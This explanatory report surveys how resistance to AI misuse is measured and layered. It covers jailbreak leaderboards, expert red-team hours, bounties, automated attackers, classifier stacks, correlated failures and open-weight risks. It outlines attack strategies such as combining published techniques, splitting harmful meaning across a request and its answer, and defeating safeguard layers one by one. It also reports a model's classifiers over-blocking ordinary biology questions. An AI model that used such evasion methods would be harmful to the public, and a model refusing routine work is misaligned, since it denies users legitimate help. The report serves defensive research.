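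## How is resistance to deliberate misuse measured?

In July 2026, FAR.AI, the non-profit that helped run the Ditchley meeting, asked leading models for help with 360 dangerous tasks, ten times each and without any jailbreak. It counted a request as answered if at least one of the ten replies gave real help. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Leaderboard* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one of the 360 requests, so this test did not distinguish them. FAR.AI then attacked both models with the same 1,500 jailbreaks. On Gemini, 249 of the jailbreaks worked for at least three-quarters of the requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking, while none worked that well on GPT-5.6 Sol.

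The tests with plain requests measured what happens when someone gives up after a refusal. An attacker keeps trying and needs to find only one method that works, so the useful measure is how much time or money the search takes.

Evaluators mostly search for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of AISI's red team, Davies distinguishes finding one from getting a model to say something toxic once. Building a weapon would take many exchanges with a model, and an attacker who needed a new trick for each one would make slow progress.

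Some measures take less work, such as the "Resilience Gap" calculated by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The gap is how far a system's safety score falls when testers add widely known jailbreaks to their prompts. If a system answers safely 99 percent of the time on ordinary prompts and 80 percent under attack, the gap is 19 points. Anyone can repeat such a test, and it is useful for comparing products. But a developer can close the gap by blocking those jailbreaks, and the score would then be little help in estimating how long an attacker needs to find another.

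### How such a test is run

Testers first need a set of requests that the model should refuse. FAR.AI used 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were plainly harmful. The other half stated no bad intention but asked for technical details with little or no innocent use. Two outside experts reviewed each of these technical requests, and they agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones.

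The line is even harder to draw in cybersecurity. Anthropic points out that professionals hired to test a company's defences do much of what a criminal would, and that the difference is who does it and with whose permission. Anthropic expects Claude Fable 5 to block such work until the company has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are legitimate. A different developer might allow the same requests, and someone testing that developer's model who got answers to them would not have bypassed any safeguard. FAR.AI checked for this by asking the four models on its leaderboard to judge each request, and they rated all but one of the requests as harmful in every case.

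The result also depends on who attacks and what access they have. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes experts who spend hours on one system, study how it responds and invent new attacks. FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance, each consisting of one message and sometimes a scripted follow-up, so they did not adapt when the model refused. An attacker who has the model's weights can retrain it instead of looking for a jailbreak, and AISI points out that they can also switch off any filters around it. Testers should also report whether the company would normally have banned their accounts, since having to keep opening new ones slows a criminal down.

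Evaluators then have to decide which answers count as successful attacks. FAR.AI used three automated graders, which checked whether an answer complied with the request, whether it was relevant, and whether it contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. An answer counted only if it passed all three. Members of FAR.AI's red team also labelled 600 answers by hand. Measured against those labels, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless answers and missed 23.6 percent of the successful attacks.

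Those misses make the three-quarters criterion much stricter than it sounds. If the graders miss successes evenly, a jailbreak has to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent. In biology, where the graders missed a third of successes, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67 percent on average and would not qualify. This may be part of the reason FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 also blocked more than 80 percent of plain biology requests before the model began to answer, and ten jailbreaks did meet the criterion for biology on the older Grok 4.3.

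Neither FAR.AI nor AISI treats a detailed answer as proof of danger. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct, and AISI warns that its compliance rates do not show whether a novice could use the information. Public claims of jailbreaks are often checked even less. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, reported on a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

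Finally, the testers need a rule for when to stop. AISI's experts work until they have a universal jailbreak and record the hours. FAR.AI had a fixed list of 1,500 attacks, and running every one on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so it eliminated the weak ones early:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | half |
| Second | 24 new ones | half |
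| Third | all 72 | three-quarters |

The first stage takes few resources and rarely rejects an effective jailbreak. A jailbreak that scores 75 percent in the long run has less than a 3 percent chance of failing this stage by bad luck.

### AISI's measure: hours of expert work

By late 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. AISI considers a universal jailbreak strong only if the forbidden information the jailbreak extracts is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

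AISI compared the effort needed to break two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose each result comes from one search, and the expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of work. Two equally strong systems would then differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one comparison out of 20. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, and it is even less likely because the old public attack no longer sufficed. But the figure of 40 is imprecise, and a ratio of 10 or 100 would not have been very surprising.

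The improvement was also narrow. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Across companies, the time needed to break the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in domains that were otherwise defended.

AISI found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It used data from a public competition, run with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many different models, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a hard science exam. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance. According to Davies, resistance rose slightly with capability, but by far less than the fortyfold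 change, which AISI attributes to what companies had spent on building and testing safeguards. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for instance if it can read a language that the weaker program monitoring it cannot.

In spring 2026, AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work, and that it worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the changes worked because the version it received had a configuration error. OpenAI also hired outside red teams and says that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and verified. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it knew about.

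Six hours is again a single result. On the same assumption of a constant chance of success, it is compatible with an average search time from about 1.5 hours to about 240 hours.

### FAR.AI's measure: dollars

FAR.AI wanted a test it could run identically on every company's models. Its researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million valid ones, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They sent several hundred thousand prompts in total, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

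| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 (estimate) |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more efficiently. On the two weaker models, the expert's success rates were higher in the domains where the random search's were also higher.

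Newer models were not reliably more resistant to jailbreaks. The expert's attacks found biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. The announcement says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but the full results contradict this for biology.

The dollar figures depend on the method of calculation. The simplest method divides the money spent on attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which makes cyber Grok 4.5's cheapest domain to jailbreak, at $24. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and counting near-duplicates separately overstates the number of weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a first jailbreak, with a correction for near-duplicates. This estimate put cyber at $206, the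 most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 had failed. The models ranked in the same order under every variation the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

The prices also apply only to attackers who already have FAR.AI's software. For other attackers, they show which model is harder to break but not how much breaking it would cost.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the results. It requires that no known or easily found jailbreak built from the listed techniques reliably gets practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI reasons that some companies already withstand these attacks using publicly described defences, so the others could too. A model that fails is clearly behind the state of the art, but one that passes may still be easy to break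 in some other way, and FAR.AI says that passing does not certify anything. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

This seems a sensible use of the test, because people can agree that a $58 jailbreak is unacceptable much more easily than they can agree on how expensive a jailbreak should be.

### What a search that finds nothing shows

The rule of three applies to attacks as well as to ordinary questions. If 1,000 attacks drawn at random all fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 330 attacks drawn the same way would succeed. If there are 100 million possible combinations, about 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

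FAR.AI's bound of about $14,000 comes from the same rule. It estimates the least an attacker would have to spend on average, assuming they searched the way FAR.AI did. The bound is the same wherever the random search found nothing, whether for Fable 5 on explosives or Grok 4.5 on biology. It therefore reflects the size of the search and can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a search ten times as large had also found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times as high for the same models.

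A different method of attack might cost far less. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they were too expensive to run on so many requests, but it notes that they can work especially well against the best-defended models. In February 2026, AISI had announced an automated technique of this kind that produced universal jailbreaks against the strongest systems.

GPT-5.5 is the only model for which both FAR.AI and AISI have published a result. FAR.AI attacked it at the end of June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak, though AISI's expert had found one in six hours that spring. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour for the expert's time, that jailbreak cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the bound that FAR.AI calculated for models where it found none. OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests, which may explain the different results. Alternatively, the changes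 may not have worked, and FAR.AI's fixed list of attacks, assembled from known parts, may have been unable to expose the weakness that the expert found by experimenting. The published results are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

AISI's finding that every system breaks is compatible with FAR.AI's finding that two did not, because the attackers differed. FAR.AI's test separates models that fall to low-effort, known attacks from models that don't, while AISI's test estimates how long the more resistant models last against a specialist. Where the tests overlap, their results agree: resistance varies greatly between companies and between subjects, biology is among the best-defended subjects, and companies that invested in safeguards made their models more resistant.

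There is less evidence for later models. None of the posts that AISI published up to late October 2026 gives the number of expert hours that a model later than GPT-5.5 withstood. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement for a single model generation. But the set is fixed, and an attacker would concentrate on whatever still works. The refusal rate is also only loosely connected to whether testers can break a model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41 percent of the requests in OpenAI's set, yet it was one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break. OpenAI's set may be harder than FAR.AI's, or the filters around the model may have stopped what the model itself did not refuse.

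### Defences that fell once attackers adapted

Many defences have done well in their inventors' tests and badly afterwards. The first were for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. They broke six completely and a seventh partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen of the defences they examined, even though the inventors had tried to test against attackers who adapt to the defence.

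In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

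The inventors could test a defence only against the attacks they knew or could think of, and they usually stopped when those attacks failed, so they could miss a weakness even if they were careful. The next attacker starts with a description of the defence and has a strong incentive to keep trying new attacks.

Something similar has happened with commercial systems. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a new method of safety training, after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* describes three groups of researchers who each said they had jailbroken it within a day. Two of them reported getting instructions for a Molotov cocktail, one in three messages and the other in four. This evidence is limited, because the groups had obtained individual answers, not universal jailbreaks, and how to make a Molotov cocktail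 is widely known. OpenAI's testers may well have spent most of their hours on more dangerous subjects. Still, someone who knew only that GPT-5 had been through 5,000 hours of testing would probably not have predicted that researchers would report jailbreaks within a day.

In two years of AISI's work, the attackers came up with something more sophisticated every time the defenders made progress, and Davies thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" where dedicated adversaries are concerned. But in the same talk, Davies presents the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours as real progress. Many people who could have copied a public attack can't carry out one that takes a specialist a working day. The record doesn't make measurement pointless, but it is a strong reason not to trust a test whose attackers knew nothing about the defence.

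### Bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report a weakness. Software companies have used bug bounties for decades. For AI safeguards, they have the advantage of attracting people the company would never have thought to hire, and the company pays mostly for success.

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version, which refused fewer innocent requests, to the public for a week. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

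The second result is consistent with the first. By the rule of three, after 3,000 hours without a success, the true rate could still be as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, another 3,700 hours would be expected to produce nearly four. Anthropic says an external bounty programme for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. By the same rule, this result excludes rates above about one per 330 hours for people like those who took part. If 100,000 curious users then spent an hour each on the released model, as many as 300 successes would still be consistent with it.

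Hours of effort are a poor measure of resistance because a beginner's hour counts the same as an AISI specialist's. A bounty also misses whatever people choose not to report. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may instead keep it, publish it for attention, or sell it to a buyer who pays more.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, whereas conventional cybersecurity built such a system decades ago. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds many jailbreaks. They also say that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. If so, poor reporting channels leave jailbreaks unfixed that the company could easily have fixed, and they distort measurements of resistance to misuse, since a developer that hears of few jailbreaks may conclude that few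 exist.

### Automated attackers and the falling cost of attack

A shortage of expert time limits both attackers and testers, but AI models can now do some of the work. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It practised against several of them in simulated settings such as email, web browsing and coding, and both the attacks and the defences improved over many rounds. OpenAI concentrated on prompt injection, so the results are less directly relevant to requests for weapons. OpenAI's researchers say GPT-Red found a kind of attack they had not seen before, and that training against it made GPT-5.6 their most robust release up to then.

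An automated attacker can also give a better measurement. AISI's specialists can make only a few searches per model, so the uncertainty around the six-hour figure is wide. A program can repeat the search a hundred times from different starting points, which lets the tester report an average and a range. The tester can rerun it after every change to the safeguards. But all hundred searches will miss the same kinds of attack, because they use the same program. A developer that trains its model against one attacker and then tests it with the same attacker will overestimate the model's resistance to misuse.

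Criminals can also automate the search for jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak takes a specialist six hours today. Few such specialists exist, and most of them have well-paid legitimate work. If a program can do the same search for $1,000 of computing, anyone with the program and $1,000 can get the jailbreak, and the safeguard loses much of its value even though it hasn't changed. A cost-to-jailbreak figure therefore applies only to one model and the attack tools available in the month it was measured.

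AISI argues that strong safeguards are worth having even if they only delay misuse. Developing a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year, so somebody will eventually offer a dangerous capability without safeguards. Until then, good safeguards on the most capable systems can keep it from most malicious users while governments and others prepare. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". The delay lasts only while every system with that capability is well protected, because attackers can choose the weakest one. If one company's model resists attack for seven hours but a rival's equally capable model gives the same help for $58, the first model's safeguards don't delay the attacker.

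Developers can at least keep their own figures current. OpenAI says it retested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Passing the retest shows that the earlier jailbreaks are still blocked. The new rounds measure how well Astra resists those particular attackers, so OpenAI will need to repeat them whenever someone builds a better attacker.

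## How much protection do several layers of safeguards give?

Attackers keep finding ways past individual safeguards, so developers combine several and hope that each will stop some of what the others miss, an approach engineers call defence in depth. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) shows the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, where harm gets through only if the holes line up.

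A developer can add a layer of safeguards at each stage of a model's life. It can remove dangerous material from the training data and then train the model to refuse harmful requests. After release, smaller AI models called classifiers can check users' messages and the model's answers. The developer can also search past conversations for signs of misuse, ban the accounts responsible, and restrict the most dangerous abilities to customers who verify their identity. It can patch the safeguards when someone reports a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this approach, in which no single mechanism is a perfect defence but the combination makes the model very difficult to misuse. The degree of difficulty depends on how often the same attack defeats several layers.

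### The arithmetic of a shared weakness

Suppose three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. But suppose one attack in twenty defeats all three, perhaps because it uses a language that none of them handles well. Then at least 5 percent of attacks get through, fifty times as many.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance that a common cause defeats two barriers from the chance that they fail independently. With three equally good layers, the combined chance of failure is

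*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³,

where *c* is the chance of a common-cause failure and *q* is the chance that each layer misses an attack in the absence of one. In the example *c* is 5 percent. For each layer to miss 10 percent overall, *q* must be about 5.3 percent, and the total comes to 5.01 percent. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower it only to 5.00. Even a common cause that affects one attack in 1,000 would roughly double the original 0.1 percent.

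The assumption of independence matters even more with more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which independent protections would all fail together only once in 10 billion times, then considers whether AI safety techniques share failure modes.

These percentages also hold only if the mix of attacks stays the same. If somebody publishes one of the 5 percent of attacks that defeat every layer, other attackers will copy it, and the share of attacks that get through could approach 100 percent until the developer patches the weakness.

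### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote, which helps only if they rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions failed independently, using 27 that programmers at two universities wrote from one specification.

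Each version went through a million tests. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, described the versions as individually extremely reliable, but found that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for engineers, quotes the original conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level."

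Knight and Leveson limited that conclusion to the one problem they had set. Supporters of N-version programming still criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when the software must be extremely reliable. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, showing that they fail together only once in 10 billion would take about 30 billion runs without a joint failure.

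Programs written by people who have never met can fail on the same input because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. Safeguards can fail together for the same reason. Suppose a tenth of attacks are hard to recognise, and each of three layers misses 90 percent of those but only about 1 percent of the rest. Each layer then misses about 10 percent of all attacks. Even if the layers' failures are otherwise independent, about 7.3 percent of attacks get past all three.

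AI may make shared failures more common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites two 2026 studies that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents and found substantial common failure. It also cites earlier research in which models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. Two legally and financially separate companies may also share blind spots because they license the same model.

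### What happens when researchers measure the whole stack

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five "gates" that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Four were language models acting as judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text. The test included 560 actions that a gate should block.

| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
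|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| One AI judge and the rules | 10.5% and 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules were less accurate than the second judge, but adding them to the first judge gave much more protection than adding the second judge did. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but it caught no more of the cases that three judges together had missed. A developer who chooses layers by their individual scores could therefore adopt improvements that add no protection.

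The tests of these gates did not include an attacker. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 percent of the harmful actions in a set drawn from areas they were not written for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use an attacker. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older and small open model, and had a search program look for jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests, with full knowledge of the defence it faced. They also give the exact formula for two layers that see the same input. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, both miss

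*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses and is zero if they are independent. Yang's two judges had a correlation of about 0.43, enough to raise their joint misses almost fivefold.

Without safeguards, the attacks on Vicuna succeeded 74 percent of the time. One layer, a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers, cut this to 3 percent. All seven layers together cut it to 2 percent, but the difference between 2 and 3 percent could easily be chance. The other six layers each let through between 65 and 75 percent of attacks when tested alone. Multiplying those six rates predicts that 14 percent of attacks would get past all six layers, but 57 percent did. The prediction is far too low because Vicuna resists about a quarter of the attacks without any safeguards. Each of the six rates includes that resistance, so multiplying them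 counts it six times.

A more careful prediction counted only the requests on which each of the six layers had failed when used alone. It came to 47 percent, which was still too optimistic. The full stack of seven also refused 83 of 100 innocent requests written to resemble harmful ones, including 23 that no layer refused on its own. Vicuna without safeguards refused eight of them.

These numbers don't apply to current commercial systems, and they varied even within the study, where a second attack program got 19 percent of its attempts past the guard model. But they are a good reason for developers to attack the assembled system instead of calculating its strength from tests of the parts. Attackers may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time, as McKenzie and colleagues did in a study cited by Alotaibi and Ahmed. If three independent layers each miss 10 percent of attacks, an attacker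 who learns nothing from failure needs about 1,000 tries. An attacker who can see which layer stopped each attempt, and can keep the parts that work, might need about ten tries per layer, or 30 in all.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Much of the evidence on commercial safeguards concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. They used a language model without refusal training to write example requests and answers based on the rules. They then paraphrased and translated these examples, added known jailbreak techniques, and trained one classifier to read users' inputs and another to read the model's outputs. The output classifier scores an answer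 as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the prototype during the 3,000-hour bounty, but it refused far too many innocent requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it on jailbreaks they had kept out of its training. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the success rate of attacks fell from 86 to 4.4 percent. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3.8 million extra refusals a day for a service with a billion daily queries.

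One report during the bounty looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had detected the harmful answer, but a software error let through up to 128 more tokens afterwards. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed this error.

The design's two classifiers also shared a weakness. One read only the request and the other only the answer, so an attacker could split the harmful meaning between request and answer, for example by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. A second output classifier of the same kind would have had the same weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the request. To save money, it later added a cheap classifier that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version,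 the screen is a probe, a simple calculation on activations that the protected model produces anyway. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the better classifier.

Paid attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

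| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clear, and Anthropic says the final version adds about 1 percent to the computing required. The evidence of greater robustness is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, with a 12 percent chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had eight, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so the improvement over the older design is probably real, but the counts are too small to rank the newer systems. Anthropic also changed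 the questions and the payments between rounds.

In about 1,700 hours, no participant found a universal jailbreak in the final version. The bounty had also found none in the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and that the probe and a classifier worked better together than either did alone. This fits Yang's finding that safeguards combine better when their mechanisms differ. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results give reason not to rely on this, since their probe of Vicuna's middle layer blocked 89 percent of plain harmful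 requests but none of the optimised jailbreaks. However, their probes were simpler than Anthropic's, and their attack program could check every attempt against the probe, which a customer of a commercial service normally cannot do.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a service handles a billion queries a day and one in a million is malicious. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent queries will flag about a million of them a day. Even if it also catches all 1,000 malicious queries, about 999 of every 1,000 flags will be false. If the company had a person spend one minute on each flag, it would need more than 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. If it automatically blocked every flagged query, it would turn away about a million legitimate queries a day.

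The developer can reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but then it misses more attacks. For Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic accepted more false alarms, with classifiers that blocked a large "safety margin" of probably harmless requests. At launch they blocked almost all biology queries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that even "What is protein?" triggered them. To limit the disruption, Anthropic sent flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut these diversions by about 85 percent in biology. The new classifier still diverts professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

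Patching can also add false alarms. Soon after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the American government restricted foreign access to the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flags more innocent coding requests. It is doubtful that the patch was worth the extra false alarms. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who read the Amazon report, denied that it showed a jailbreak, because the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work.

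An account's history gives better evidence than a single query. If 50 million people send the billion queries, 20 each, and false alarms are random, only about 56 innocent people will get three or more flags in a day. Somebody trying hundreds of jailbreaks will usually get many more than three. But false alarms are not random, and a virologist's normal work may set off the filter every few minutes. A patient attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts.

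Monitoring accounts also means examining what customers write, and some businesses don't want their data stored. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system meant to combine automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention.

Identity checks help with both the virologist and the attacker with many accounts. OpenAI requires applicants for its biology programme to have a verifiable identity, an institution and a research purpose that fits the institution's work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company sells one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only approved customers can use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards are designed to permit security and life-science work. A clever prompt does not defeat an identity check, so this layer should fail on different occasions from a classifier.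 It can still fail if an approved customer is dishonest or loses a password.

A safeguard must also be switched on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. No attacker was involved, and testing the classifiers' accuracy would not have exposed the gap. Some layers also take time to add. When the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect in June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

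### Models that anyone can download

Most of these layers depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the developer has no accounts to ban and can't patch copies already on other people's machines. Users can also switch off the filters, and AISI reports that they can cheaply remove the refusal training. In the example of three layers, removing them all raises the share of missed attacks from 0.1 percent to 100 percent.

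Filtering the training data is more promising for these models, because a jailbreak can't bring out what a model never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But developers can hardly be sure of removing every dangerous passage from such large datasets, and AISI considers it unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be. The protection is also only partly durable, since someone who has the missing material can retrain the model on it or paste it into a conversation, though they would first have to know what to look for and find it.

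Attackers can also switch to a less protected model. Moussouris argued that the restrictions on Fable 5 hurt defenders more than attackers because open-weight and Chinese models fell outside the export controls.

### Buying time to adapt

Despite these limits, AISI values strong safeguards because they provide an "adaptation buffer", the delay before malicious people can cheaply use a dangerous ability. In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how long the buffer lasts. If that lag holds for dangerous abilities too, and open-weight developers find no lasting protection, then even perfect safeguards on the leading closed models would delay misuse by less than a year after release. Defenders can gain some extra time if developers give them access before the public gets it.

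How much a few months help depends on the threat. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. They can use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have an equally good model, and a software company can often release a fix within days. Preparing for a new biological weapon could involve developing vaccines, building stockpiles and training hospital staff, much of which would probably take longer than a few months.

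## Can robustness be proved mathematically?

Tests and layered safeguards can miss an attack that nobody has tried, whereas a mathematical proof can rule out every attack of a given kind. Researchers have such proofs for image classifiers, provided the attacker changes the image only slightly. They have proved much less about language models, mainly because it is hard to state mathematically what an attacker may do and what counts as harm.

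### Randomised smoothing

In principle, a defender could check every possible small change to a picture, but by 2019 no exact method of doing so had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the best possible guarantee for randomised smoothing, a method that others had recently proposed. Their approach did not require looking inside the network.

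A computer stores a picture as a long list of brightness values, here scaled from 0 to 1. The defender makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier labels each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier answers with the most common label. Let *pA* be the chance that a noisy copy gets that label and *pB* the chance that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the picture by less than

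R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

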